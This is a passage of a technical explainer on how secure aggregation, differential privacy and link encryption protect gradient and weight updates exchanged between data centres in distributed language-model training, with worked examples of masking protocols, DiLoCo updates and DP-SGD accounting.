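# Secure aggregation and differential privacy as protections for training updates sent between sites

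## How training sites exchange updates and what a wiretap could take

Secure aggregation and differential privacy protect the updates that computers exchange when they train a machine-learning model together. Secure aggregation hides each participant's update and reveals only the total. Differential privacy adds random noise to hide the influence of any single training record. Both are standard in federated learning, where the training data stay with many separate owners, such as phone users or hospitals, who send only updates to a shared model. A company that trains one large model at several of its own data centres sends very similar updates over long links that someone could tap. Whether either method would help there depends on what the updates contain and whom the company distrusts.

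A language model consists of a fixed procedure for predicting text and a long list of numbers, called weights, that the procedure uses. Training usually starts from random weights and repeats one step many times. In each step, the computer runs the model on a batch of text, calculates how a small change in each weight would change the prediction error, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The list of these sensitivities is called the gradient. It has one number for each weight, so it is as long as the list of weights.

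One building may not hold enough hardware for a large training run. Douillard, Feng and colleagues argued in *DiLoCo* (2023) that a single cluster with very many accelerators (the chips that do the training) is difficult to build and maintain, and that several smaller clusters might be easier to find. Each data centre or cluster in a joint run is called a site. Every site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data. The copies would diverge if the sites trained them separately, so the sites exchange updates. An update is either a gradient computed on a site's share of the data or the change in the site's weights after many local steps. The aggregate is the sum or average of all the sites' updates, and it determines the next weights.

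### Gradients at every step

In ordinary data-parallel training, the sites exchange gradients at every step. They start from identical weights, each computes a gradient on its own batch, and then they perform an all-reduce. *MSCCL++* (2025), a paper on communication software for GPUs, defines this as summing the partial results of all participants and giving the total to each of them. Each site applies the same total to the same weights, so the copies stay identical without any site having to send its weights.

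In the simplest all-reduce, every participant sends its whole gradient to every other. With p participants and a gradient of size M, each sends (p − 1) × M. The widely used alternative is a ring, in which each participant sends only to its neighbour. This reduces the traffic per participant to about 2(p − 1)/p × M, according to *The Life of a Token* (2026). For eight participants, that is 1.75M instead of 7M.

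What a wiretap captures depends on the order in which the pieces of each update travel. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) uses a ring of three GPUs as an example. In the same ring with three sites instead of GPUs, A would send only to B, B only to C, and C only to A, and each site would split its gradient into three blocks.

1. A sends its own block 1 to B, B sends its own block 2 to C, and C sends its own block 3 to A.
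2. Each site adds its version of the block it has just received and passes the partial sum on. A therefore sends B the sum of C's and A's block 3.
3. Each site adds its version once more and now holds the finished total of one block. B has block 3, C has block 1 and A has block 2.
4. The finished totals travel round the ring in two further moves, until every site has all three.

Over one training step, the link from A to B carries a third of A's gradient exactly as A computed it, the sum of A's and C's gradients for another third, and two thirds of the finished aggregate. The total of block 3 never crosses that link, because B completes it. With only two sites, both send over a single connection, and a tap on it reveals both gradients in full. Each site sends half of its own gradient and half of the total, and subtracting each site's half from the matching total gives the half that the other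 site didn't send. This arithmetic treats a site as one participant, but real clusters sum internally first and may run several rings. *Demystifying NCCL* (2025) describes how NVIDIA's communication library passes partly summed blocks from neighbour to neighbour in the same way.

An eavesdropper on an all-reduce records only changes to the model. To work out the weights, they would need an earlier copy of them, the state of the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and every aggregate since that copy was made. Douillard and colleagues estimate that conventional training sends data every few hundred milliseconds, so the recording would have to be long and close to complete.

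### Weight changes after many local steps

Long-distance links handle exchanges that frequent poorly. In DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), each site receives the current shared weights, trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data, and then sends only the difference between its starting and ending weights. A second, "outer" optimiser averages these differences and uses the average to update the shared weights for the next round.

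Douillard and colleagues chose H = 500. With eight workers and a small model of 150 million weights, they reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 15.02. Ordinary data-parallel training on the same amount of data reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as much. Ordinary data-parallel training is the special case of DiLoCo in which H is 1 and the local rule is plain gradient descent.

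Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, used the scheme to train one model on three supercomputers in the Netherlands, Finland and the United States, up to 7,400 km apart. Each site takes H = 100 local steps from the shared weights w. It uploads its change, Δ (new weights minus old; Douillard and colleagues write the difference the other way round), with a count of the tokens, or word fragments, that it has processed. The server gives each site a share p in proportion to its tokens and computes

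v′ = w + 0.7 × (p₁Δ₁ + p₂Δ₂ + p₃Δ₃)

w′ = v′ + 0.9 × (v′ − v)

Here v is the result of the upper line in the previous round, and w′ is the new set of shared weights. The outer learning rate, 0.7, moves the weights 70% of the way towards the sites' average. The momentum, 0.9, then pushes them further in the direction v has just moved. Suppose that one weight and its v both start at 1.00, and that three sites with equal shares report changes of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The average change is 0.15, so v′ is 1.105 and w′ is 1.1995. The weight has therefore moved by 0.1995, which is more than the average change. With 1 in place of 0.7 and 0 in place of 0.9, the rule becomes federated averaging, the classic algorithm of federated learning, and the new weights are the weighted average of the sites' weights.

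The scheme reduced model quality, at least in this run. The three-site model ended at a perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 for a version that the same researchers trained at one site. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, reports better outcomes in larger experiments, with results comparable to those of data-parallel training for models of up to 9 billion weights.

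For a wiretap, the main difference between DiLoCo and an all-reduce is the return traffic. Each DiLoCo site sends its weight change and token count, and receives w′, the entire current model. In the run by Palanciyan and colleagues, each of these return messages was 1.32 GiB. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) also describes sending the updated model to every replica. In *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a site that restarts after a crash also downloads the latest global model. Anyone who can read one of these downloads has the current model without needing earlier updates or the starting weights.

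In some versions, the sites average their changes by all-reduce and each applies the outer rule to its own copy, so only changes cross the link. In Google's decoupled version, the sites instead send pieces of the weights themselves to a central synchroniser and receive updated pieces back. The team cut the model into 24 fragments and exchanged one at every step. A tap on either direction of one site's connection would therefore collect a complete copy within about 24 steps, though some fragments would be slightly older than others.

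### The secrets and the observers

A model's weights are the most obvious thing to steal. Anyone who has them can run the model or train it further without the developer's permission and without paying most of the cost of making it.

Updates can also leak the training data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes how this can happen with a model that predicts the next word on a phone keyboard. Such a model commonly has some weights that each belong to one vocabulary word. The gradient for such a weight is non-zero only if the user's text contained that word, so the non-zero entries reveal which words the user recently typed. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) notes that the previous model and one user's update can together be enough to infer a training example.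 Both examples involve a single person's update. A site's update in a large training run combines gradients from far more text, and experiments are needed to determine how much of that text can be recovered.

An eavesdropper may also want to know which site contributed what. In federated learning this is often the whole concern. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that the sum of the updates alone reveals to the server that one or more users typed a given word, but not which users. The stakes look lower for a developer, though not zero. In one run by Palanciyan and colleagues, the American machine, Frontier, completed 1,181 blocks of training data, the Finnish one 649 and the Dutch one 215. Anyone who read the token counts in such a run would learn roughly how much work each machine was doing.

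*Concentrated Differentially Private and Utility Preserving Federated Learning* (2020) considers three possible attackers: a server that follows the protocol but is curious, devices that collude with the server or with one another, and an outside passive eavesdropper, who listens to all messages without injecting or blocking any. It matters how many links the eavesdropper can reach.

A tap on one link of a DiLoCo run with a central server captures one site's updates and, in the other direction, the new weights. A tap on every link also captures the other sites' updates. The eavesdropper would then learn more about the data and about which site contributed what, but almost nothing more about the model, because one download already contains it. In a ring of three or more sites, tapping every link also reveals more of the model, because each link alone misses some of the blocks.

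The aggregator is the server that adds up the updates. It receives each site's update separately, and in DiLoCo it usually holds the shared weights too. A ring has no aggregator. Luo and colleagues first planned to place different layers of the model at different sites and connect the sites directly, but switched to a central server because institutional firewalls made such connections unreliable. The remaining observer is another site, which receives the aggregate or the new weights in every round and already has a copy of the model because it needs one to train.

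### Whom the participants distrust

Avent and colleagues define federated learning as several clients solving a learning problem under the coordination of a central server, while each client's raw data stay where they are. Bonawitz and colleagues describe secure aggregation as a tool for "mutually distrustful parties". The owner of a phone, for example, fears that the server, and perhaps other participants, will recover her messages from her update. She does not mind the server having the sum of the updates, because she agreed to help produce it.

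The survey by Avent and colleagues lists as possible adversaries the clients, the server, the analysts who work with the resulting models and the people who use the final model. It does not list someone eavesdropping on the network, presumably because ordinary encryption already protects against that.

A developer gains little by hiding updates from one of its own sites to another, because it runs them all, decides which data go where and keeps the weights at each. Avent and colleagues name geographically distributed data centres as possible participants in federated learning, but in the federated settings they describe, no client can see another's data, whereas in ordinary data-centre training any machine can read any part of the dataset. A single-owner run across several sites is geographically spread out like federated learning but has the open data access of ordinary data-centre training.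 Even in the cross-facility run, whose three supercomputers belong to different institutions, each site held an identical copy of the whole (public) dataset, and a coordinator assigned the blocks to train on.

*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces DiLoCo's ideas to federated learning on consumer devices, where privacy or bandwidth limits prevented pooling the data. Douillard and colleagues used the same arithmetic in DiLoCo because it needs little communication, and protecting privacy was not their aim.

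Federated learning guards against adversaries at the ends of the link, while a developer training across its own sites is guarding against a wiretapper in the middle. A federated server is supposed to receive the aggregate, but for a developer the aggregate is a large part of what a thief would need to follow the model. A defence's value to the developer therefore depends on who else can read the aggregate. A developer that rents a site or worries about an insider at one also has some reason to distrust the ends of the link.

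### The defences

Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets an aggregator learn the sum of the updates and nothing more about any one of them. In the usual design, each participant adds pseudorandom vectors, called masks, to its update. The masked update looks random to anyone without the key, and the masks cancel out when the updates are summed.

Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one unit of data barely changes the probability of any output. This privacy unit may be one text sequence, one person's data or one site's whole dataset. Two numbers, epsilon and delta, measure the strength of the guarantee, with smaller values meaning stronger privacy. In training, the guarantee usually comes from DP-SGD, a form of gradient descent that limits the size of each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise to the sum.

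Link encryption is ordinary encryption of everything sent over a connection, using keys that only the two ends hold. Someone who taps the line records bytes that are useless without a key, but both ends work with the unencrypted data.

Course material from the Open University distinguishes encryption that covers the whole path between two end systems from encryption that equipment applies afresh on each stretch of the path. The second kind leaves data unencrypted at every node along the way, so, according to the same material, the protection is only as good as the security of those nodes. A developer therefore wants the keys held only at its sites. Even then, encryption ordinarily leaves the size and timing of messages visible. From a message of 1.32 GiB, an eavesdropper who assumes two bytes per weight could estimate that the model has about 0.7 billion weights.

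A defence may protect one secret from an observer but leave another exposed to the same observer, so each combination of secret and observer needs separate analysis.

| Observer | Weights | Training data | Which site contributed what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap on one link | open | open | open |
| Tap on every link | open | open | open |
| Aggregator | open | open | open |
| Another site | already has them | open | open |

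## What the proofs say secure aggregation hides

A team at Google designed the standard secure aggregation protocol for phones that train a keyboard model together, and outlined it in 2016. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) set out the full protocol and proved its main security property. The proof concerns what the server and the phones can learn about one another's updates. A wiretapper is neither, so the proof applies to a tap only indirectly, through the messages it records. The protocol works the same way if training sites replace the phones and an aggregator replaces the server.

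### Masks that cancel out

The protocol adds whole numbers, and the total starts again from 0 when it reaches a fixed limit. If the limit is 32, then 30 + 5 gives 3. Each site first scales its update and rounds it to whole numbers small enough to keep the total below the limit.

Every pair of sites then agrees on a random number, called the pair mask. The lower-numbered site adds the mask to its update, and the higher-numbered site subtracts it. Suppose three sites have updates of 5, 7 and 2. Sites 1 and 2 share the mask 11, sites 1 and 3 share 20, and sites 2 and 3 share 9.

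| Site | Update | Masks | Message, modulo 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | + 11 + 20 | 36, which wraps to 4 |
| 2 | 7 | − 11 + 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | − 20 − 9 | −27, which wraps to 5 |
| Total | 14 | 0 | 14 |

The aggregator adds the messages 4, 5 and 5 and gets 14, the true total. It doesn't need to know any of the masks, because each one is added once and subtracted once. A real update is a long list of numbers, and each number gets its own masks.

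Traffic would greatly increase if sites sent each other masks as long as the updates. Each pair of sites therefore agrees on a short seed and uses a pseudorandom generator to expand it into a mask, a long list of numbers that look random to anyone without the seed. The sites obtain the seed by Diffie–Hellman key agreement. Each site keeps a secret key and publishes a public key computed from it. Each site in a pair then combines its own secret key with the other's public key, and both get the same seed. Someone who has only the two public keys cannot feasibly compute the seed.

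An attacker who can alter messages could replace the public keys with their own. Bonawitz and colleagues accepted this risk in 2016 because phones usually cannot recognise each other. In the 2017 version for dishonest servers, the participants sign their keys. A developer could easily do the same because it can install signing keys at its own sites in advance.

The protocol can also compute a weighted average, which DiLoCo needs when the sites process different amounts of data. Each site multiplies its update by its token count, then masks both the product and the count. The aggregator learns the two totals and divides the total of the products by the total token count. Bonawitz and colleagues described this calculation for users with different numbers of training examples. In the run across three supercomputers, the protocol would have hidden each machine's token count from the aggregator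 and revealed only the total.

### Dropouts and the second mask

Pair masks cancel only if every message arrives. If site 3 fails after the others have masked their updates, the aggregator receives only the masked updates from sites 1 and 2, which are 4 and 5. These add up to 9, but the unmasked updates add up to 12. The difference comes from the masks 20 and 9, which site 3's message would have cancelled.

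The surviving sites could each report the seed they shared with site 3, but if another site failed during this round, its masks would need another round of reports. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that this could continue for as many rounds as there are participants. They avoid it with Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret into n shares so that any t of them recover it and fewer than t reveal nothing about it. For t = 2, the secret is the height at zero of a straight line with a random slope, and each site receives one point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point is compatible with every possible secret.

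Each site splits its secret masking key in this way before it sends its update. If the site then drops out, the aggregator can use shares from t of the others to rebuild the key and remove the leftover masks.

This repair creates a new weakness. Suppose site 3 was only slow, and its message, 5, arrives after the aggregator has rebuilt site 3's key and worked out the masks 20 and 9. Adding 29 to the message gives 34, which wraps to 2, so the aggregator learns that site 3's update is 2. A dishonest aggregator could do this deliberately by pretending that site 3 had dropped out.

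Each site therefore adds a second, private mask that no other site uses, and splits the seed for this mask into shares as well. The aggregator may then request shares of a site's masking key if the site has dropped out, or shares of its private mask's seed if it has survived. An honest site never reveals both kinds of share for the same site.

With private masks of 3, 30 and 15, the three messages become 7, 3 and 20, which add up to 30. If no site drops out, the aggregator recovers the private masks. They add up to 48, which wraps to 16, and subtracting 16 from 30 gives 14 again. If site 3's message arrives late, the aggregator can still remove its pair masks, but it gets 17 instead of 2 because the private mask of 15 remains.

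Against an aggregator that follows the rules, the protocol has four rounds.

1. Each site sends the aggregator two public keys, one for the pair masks and one for encrypting shares. The aggregator passes all the keys on to all the sites.
2. Each site chooses the seed for its private mask and splits both this seed and its masking key into shares. It encrypts each share for the site that is to hold it, and the aggregator forwards the encrypted shares.
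3. Each site adds its pair masks and its private mask to its update and sends the result.
4. The aggregator tells the sites which of them have survived. Each site sends back its shares of the survivors' private seeds and of the missing sites' masking keys, and the aggregator removes the remaining masks.

The sites also sign the list of survivors before the last round to protect against an aggregator that breaks the rules. Otherwise, it could tell some sites that site 3 had survived and others that it hadn't.

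The threshold t must be high enough that the aggregator cannot collect t shares of each kind for any one site. Honest sites each give it one share about that site, while a site that colludes with the aggregator gives it two. If c of the n sites collude, the aggregator can collect at most n + c shares, and it needs 2t to recover both secrets. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore require 2t to be greater than n + c. With three sites and no collusion, t can be 2, so one site can drop out. With one colluding site, t must be 3, and the exchange fails if any site is missing.

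### What the aggregator learns

Bonawitz and colleagues base their proof on a lemma that messages with pair masks look like random numbers, except that they have the correct total. The example is small enough to check this by counting. Someone who sees the messages 4, 5 and 5 knows that the total is 14. The updates could be 5, 7 and 2, but they could also be 1, 1 and 12, with pair masks of 0, 3 and 4 or of 1, 2 and 5. In all, 32 sets of masks fit 1, 1 and 12, and exactly 32 fit each other trio of updates with a total of 14. All masks are equally likely, so the messages are no evidence for one of these trios over another. They narrow the 32,768 possible trios to the 1,024 whose total, after wrapping, is 14, just as knowing the total alone would.

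The theorem extends this to the whole protocol, including its keys, shares and private masks. It concerns the aggregator's "view", meaning everything the aggregator holds and every message it receives. Bonawitz and colleagues prove that an efficient procedure, called a simulator, can produce a fake view that no efficient test can distinguish from the real one. The simulator receives the total of the surviving sites' updates but none of the individual updates. If some sites collude with the aggregator, the simulator also receives their updates, and the theorem holds as long as fewer than t sites collude.

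This protects the individual updates. Suppose someone had a method for extracting site 2's update from the real messages. The method would also have to work on the fake messages, because its failure would distinguish them from the real ones, which the theorem rules out. But the simulator produced those messages from the total alone, so the method could be using only the total.

The proof turns the real view into the fake one in small steps. It replaces the keys that pairs of sites have agreed on with random keys, the encrypted shares with encrypted zeros, and the output of the pseudorandom generator with truly random numbers. No efficient observer can notice any of these changes if the key agreement, encryption and generator are secure. After the last replacement, only the masked messages still depend on the updates, and by the lemma the simulator can produce those from the total.

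The guarantee could have been weaker, letting the masked messages leak slightly more than the total, or stronger, holding even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with Passive Collusion Resilience*, point out that masks expanded from short seeds cannot provide the stronger guarantee. In their setting, which has no server, each participant needs at least as much fresh key as data, so a site that sent 1.32 GiB in every exchange would use up at least 1.32 GiB of key each time. Masks from short seeds are a reasonable compromise, because ordinary link encryption also relies on short keys and on assumptions about what attackers can compute.

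The more important limit for a developer is that the theorem does not restrict what the total itself reveals about the model or, statistically, about the training data, because the simulator is given the total.

### Tapping the uploads

The aggregator receives or forwards every message in the protocol. Someone who records all the traffic but cannot read any site's memory therefore learns no more than the aggregator could, which the theorem limits to the total. How close they come to learning the total depends on how many links they can tap and whether those links are encrypted.

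An eavesdropper on one site's upload captures a single masked update. In the example with pair masks only, an eavesdropper on site 1's link would record 4. Every update from 0 to 31 fits this message equally well, and the same is true of each number in a real update. The eavesdropper would also record the public keys and, if the link is not encrypted, one share of each private seed, but neither is enough to remove a mask.

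This supports a claim in *Secure Aggregation*, a documentation page for the federated learning framework Flower, that the technique helps protect clients' privacy if someone eavesdrops on the connection between client and server. Experiments also support the claim. In *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Choi, Sohn and colleagues (2020) tried to reconstruct training images of faces from the models that participants sent. They succeeded with ordinary federated averaging, but not when the participants had masked their models. Flower's claim is about clients' privacy, but a developer also wants to protect the model.

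Tapping several uploads doesn't help unless all of them are tapped, because every pair of sites shares a mask. Sites 1 and 2 send the values 4 and 5, and their sum of 9 still contains the masks they share with site 3. To reduce the work for large groups, Choi and colleagues let each participant share masks with only some of the others, which cut the resources needed to between 20% and 30% of the original protocol's. However, the groups that share masks must overlap. If four sites used masks only between 1 and 2 and between 3 and 4, tapping the first two uploads would reveal the sum of their updates. A developer with four sites has only six pairs, so it has no reason to leave any out.

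If the sites use only pair masks, an eavesdropper who intercepts every upload can compute the total without a key. They add 4, 5 and 5 to get 14, just as the aggregator does, but the individual updates remain hidden.

Private masks prevent this only if the sites' links to the aggregator are encrypted. An eavesdropper who records 7, 3 and 20 gets 30, which is not the total, and would need the three private masks to correct it. The sites encrypt the shares of these masks for one another in round 2, so recording that round does not reveal them. In round 4, however, they send the shares to the aggregator without encrypting them again. Bonawitz and colleagues could design it this way because they assume that each user has a "private authenticated channel" to the server, which link encryption provides.

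If a developer removed the link encryption because the masks already seemed to hide the updates, the shares in round 4 would be sent unencrypted. An eavesdropper on every link could then collect enough shares to rebuild all the private masks, which would expose the total again. The private masks therefore hide the total from such an eavesdropper only if the links are encrypted, and that encryption also keeps the eavesdropper from reading the masked updates.

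Bonawitz and colleagues also claim forward secrecy for the 2016 version, meaning that an attacker who breaks into the server after the key exchange gains nothing, even from a complete log of the traffic. This would protect against someone who records messages now, hoping to steal keys later. But it can only apply to the individual updates, because the server computes the total as part of the protocol.

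### Tapping the return path

The protocol finishes when the aggregator has the total, but the sites need the result before they can continue training. In the federated learning procedure that Choi and colleagues describe, the server begins each round by sending the current global model to the participants, and the masks apply only to what the participants send back.

They therefore do not protect the weights that a central server returns in a DiLoCo run. If the aggregator returned the total instead, a tap on one site's link would record the total directly. On site 1's link in the example, the tap would record 4 going out and 14 coming back.

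Sending weights instead of the total doesn't keep the total secret for long. In the earlier DiLoCo example, a weight went from 1.00 to 1.1995 in one round, with an outer learning rate of 0.7 and a momentum of 0.9. If that was the first round, an eavesdropper who knows these settings can reverse the calculation:

v′ = (1.1995 + 0.9 × 1.00) / 1.9 = 1.105

average change = (1.105 − 1.00) / 0.7 = 0.15

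Here v′ is the weight before momentum moves it further. Each later round's calculation needs the previous round's v′, so the eavesdropper must have followed the run from its start or obtained v′ another way. They can then recover the average of the sites' changes in every round from a single link. If the weights are rounded, the recovered average is approximate.

Even if the sites in a ring all-reduce mask their gradients before adding them up, a tap on one link can capture most of the total. If the numbers in the earlier example belong to one block of the gradient, site 1 sends 4 to site 2, which adds its own 5 and sends 9 to site 3. The masks hide everything up to this point. Site 3 then adds its own 5 and gets 14, which is the finished total because all the masks have now cancelled. It sends 14 to site 1, which passes it on to site 2.

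A tap on the link from site 1 to site 2 thus records the masked 4 first and the unmasked 14 later. For this block, only the link from site 2 to site 3 never carries the total. Over all the blocks, a tap on one link yields two thirds of the aggregate, the same as without masks. With ten sites, it would yield 90%. The masks protect only the first phase of the all-reduce, in which the sites add up their gradients. The sites could prevent the exposure by also encrypting the finished totals. Some schemes keep the total encrypted throughout, but pair masks don't.

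In a third arrangement, every site sends its masked update to every other site. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Networks* (Zhang et al., 2026) analyses this setting and gives a simple scheme for it, in which the sites' keys add up to zero. Each site broadcasts its update plus its key, then adds everything it receives to its own masked update. The keys cancel, leaving the sum of the updates.

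The security condition in both papers covers what participants learn, alone or by colluding, but not what an outsider learns. An outsider who records all the messages can also add them up to recover the total. In this arrangement, tapping all of one site's traffic where it leaves the building would be enough, because that site sends its own message and receives everyone else's. With a central aggregator, the same tap would record only one masked upload and would not reveal the total until the aggregator sent it back to the site.

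### When there are only two sites

When only two sites take part, secure aggregation cannot hide their updates from each other once both know the total. If site 1 has an update of 5 and learns that the total is 12, it can subtract 5 to get site 2's update, 7. No choice of masks prevents this, because the subtraction uses only the total and site 1's own update. Zhang and colleagues therefore exclude two-party groups from their main result.

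The same subtraction works in DiLoCo, where the sites receive new weights. Suppose two sites have equal shares, and site 1 changed a weight by 0.10. If site 1 works out from the returned weight that the average change was 0.15, it can tell that the other site changed the weight by 0.20.

Larger groups have the same problem if enough of their members cooperate. Zhang and colleagues note that if all but one of the participants collude, they can subtract their own inputs from the total to get the last participant's input. Two of three sites can do this to the third. A dropout can also reduce a group of three to two, and each remaining site can then calculate the other's update from the result. Bonawitz and colleagues prove that users who collude without the server learn nothing about the others, but in their protocol the server doesn't send the users the total.

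This matters little to a developer that trusts both its sites, but it matters more if one is in a rented building and processes less sensitive data than the other. The rented site could work out every update the developer's own site sends, with or without secure aggregation. An outside eavesdropper who sees only the total can infer less than either site, because a total of 12 could be 5 and 7 or 3 and 9.

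### Whether data centres need dropout tolerance

Much of the protocol exists to handle phones that lose power or their network connection during a round, because the server can't predict which phones will finish. If each of 500 phones had a 1% chance of failing, all of them would finish in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts, so a protocol that restarted after every failure would hardly ever produce a total. Bonawitz and colleagues designed theirs to tolerate losing up to a third of the users.

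*LightSecAgg* (So, He and colleagues, 2022), which presents another secure aggregation protocol, states that tolerating dropouts makes such designs substantially more complex. It can also make them slow. In a prototype with 500 clients and 100,000 numbers per update, Bonawitz and colleagues measured about 2 seconds of server time when nobody dropped out, 62 seconds when 10% did and 143 seconds when 30% did. The time increases because the server has to regenerate the masks that each missing client shared with the remaining clients.

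Data centres fail too, but a handful of them can repeat the exchange when one does. If each site has the same 1% chance of failure, three sites would all finish in 97% of attempts. *FederBoost* (2020), a system for training decision trees jointly, assumes that its participants are large organisations that will not drop out midway, which simplifies its secure aggregation considerably. Three or four sites under one owner could make the same assumption and omit the secret shares and private masks.

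Repeating an exchange with pair masks alone carries one risk. Suppose site 3 seems to have failed, so sites 1 and 2 send the same updates again with new masks, and the aggregator gets their total of 12. If site 3's original message then arrives, the aggregator can also complete the first exchange and get 14. The difference, 2, is site 3's update. An eavesdropper who had recorded all the uploads from both attempts could do the same subtraction.

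Private masks prevent this, so they would still help a developer hide each site's update from the aggregator. A developer that trusts its aggregator and fears only wiretappers could leave out the masks and encrypt the links, which would hide the messages sent in both attempts.

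## What the proofs say differential privacy hides

Secure aggregation doesn't hide the total of the updates or what that total reveals about the training data. Differential privacy limits what the total reveals about the data, but its guarantee doesn't cover the model. The sites apply the noised total to their own weights, so someone who reads it can still track the model as it changes. Whether noise could ever hide the weights is a separate question.

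### The guarantee

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the standard definition. Take two datasets, d and d′, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra privacy unit, such as a text sequence. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

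The set S can be anything an attacker might look for, such as all the outputs that would let them work out a certain phone number. Either dataset can be d, so adding a sequence can't raise or lower the probability of any outcome by much.

For ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4. Suppose a training sequence contains a random nine-digit number. If the developer had left the sequence out, an attacker's chance of guessing the number would be one in a billion. With the sequence included, it is at most 7.4 in a billion, plus δ. The same ε gives much weaker protection against an attacker who only wants to know whether the sequence was in the training data. If they initially put the probability at 50%, the output could raise their estimate to 88%.

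Abadi and colleagues describe δ as the probability that the guarantee given by ε alone fails, and recommend keeping it below one divided by the number of records. In the example of the nine-digit number, a δ of 0.00001 would allow a success rate of 10,000 in a billion, so a small ε gives little protection if δ is too large.

The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows. Abadi and colleagues allow for an attacker who knows the whole training procedure, has the model's weights and controls all the other records in the dataset. The guarantee is weaker for repeated text. If a passage appears in two sequences, removing it changes two privacy units, so ε for the passage is 4 instead of 2, and the factor e^ε rises from 7.4 to about 55.

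### One step of DP-SGD

The noise in DP-SGD has to hide the largest contribution that any one example can make. Each step works as follows.

1. The computer picks a random batch, which includes each example with the same small probability q.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each example in the batch. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, the computer scales it down to length C. This is called clipping.
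3. It adds up the clipped gradients.
4. It adds independent Gaussian noise to every number in the sum. The standard deviation of the noise is σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier.
5. It divides the result by the expected batch size and uses it to update the weights.

Suppose a model has two weights, the limit C is 1, and a batch contains two examples with gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4). A gradient's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the lengths are 5 and 0.5. Clipping reduces the first gradient to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves the second unchanged. Their sum is (0.9, 1.2). If the noise is (+0.5, −0.3), the noised sum is (1.4, 0.9), and dividing by 2 gives (0.7, 0.45).

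Clipping ensures that adding or removing one example changes the sum of the gradients by at most C. Without it, no fixed amount of noise would be enough, because a single unusual example could have a gradient of any size.

The update in the last step can use any optimiser that works from gradients. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, use Adam, a common choice for language models. The choice of optimiser doesn't affect the guarantee, because the optimiser receives only the noised gradient.

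### From one step to a whole run

Random sampling makes each step more private than its noise alone would. Suppose that, for a record known to be in the batch, a step has ε = 1, so its presence can make an outcome at most 2.72 times as likely. If the record has only a 1% chance of being in the batch, the factor falls to

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2.72 = 1.017

This corresponds to an ε of about 0.017. The calculation holds only if the observer doesn't know which records are in the batch. If a coordinator sent each site an unencrypted list of the data to use next, an eavesdropper who read it would know when a given record was in use, and the developer could no longer count on this improvement.

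Privacy loss accumulates over the steps. Someone who saw the same contribution 100 times, each time with fresh noise, could average the results and reduce the noise to a tenth. The simplest way to account for this is to add up the values of ε, but 10,000 steps at 0.017 each would give 170, which is too large to provide a useful guarantee.

Abadi and colleagues found a much tighter bound. The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of how much more probable that output is with a given record than without it. This loss varies with the noise, and a large loss at every step is very unlikely. Their method, the moments accountant, therefore tracks the distribution of the loss instead of adding up worst cases. For a noise multiplier of 4, q = 1% and δ = 0.00001, they calculated an ε of 1.26 after 10,000 steps, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier theorem. After 40,000 steps, their ε had roughly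 doubled to 2.55.

Processing an output further cannot weaken the guarantee, as long as the processing doesn't use the training data again. If an attacker applies some calculation to the noised gradient, the result is in a set R exactly when the noised gradient is in the set of inputs that lead to R. The definition limits the probability of every such set of inputs, so it also limits the probability of the attacker's result. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021), a study of how tight these guarantees are, uses the same rule to explain why DP-SGD can safely apply the noised gradient to the model.

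### Observers before and after the noise

The standard analysis covers an eavesdropper who records every noised aggregate. It treats the result of each step as published and allows each step to depend on all the earlier ones. If a run has ε = 2, that bound holds for any sequence even when the eavesdropper has all of the run's noised aggregates.

The differential privacy guarantee also covers the weights that an aggregator returns to the sites, which masks don't protect. The aggregator calculates these weights from earlier weights and noised aggregates, so it is only processing outputs that are already protected. An eavesdropper can reverse the outer optimiser and recover every noised aggregate, but the guarantee for the training data still holds.

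*On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Heikkilä, 2024) cites a result that hiding the intermediate steps, so that outsiders see only the finished model, does not improve the privacy guarantee in general. It might help for particular models, but a developer cannot rely on this without a separate proof.

The analysis does not cover anyone who sees an update before the noise goes in. In the example with two weights, the clipped sum is (0.9, 1.2) with the second training example and (0.6, 0.8) without it. An attacker who knew the first gradient could tell with certainty whether the second training example was in the batch. The output (0.9, 1.2) has probability 1 with that example and 0 without it, so no ε satisfies the definition unless δ is 1. A real eavesdropper would rarely know the rest of the batch, but the proof does not guarantee protection that depends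 on their ignorance.

### Where the noise enters

The noise multiplier in a published result usually describes the noise in the final sum. The amount of noise in the updates a wiretapper intercepts depends on where the developer adds it. The following examples use the multiplier of 0.614 from *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a language model it trained with ε = 2, and assume four sites that each process a quarter of every batch.

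The aggregator can add all the noise after it has summed the sites' clipped gradients. *DMM* (Bienstock, Kumar and Polychroniadou, 2024) calls this the central setting, in which users trust a server with their raw gradients. A developer may trust its aggregator too, but the raw gradients must cross the links to reach it, so a tap on an upload would record an update with no noise.

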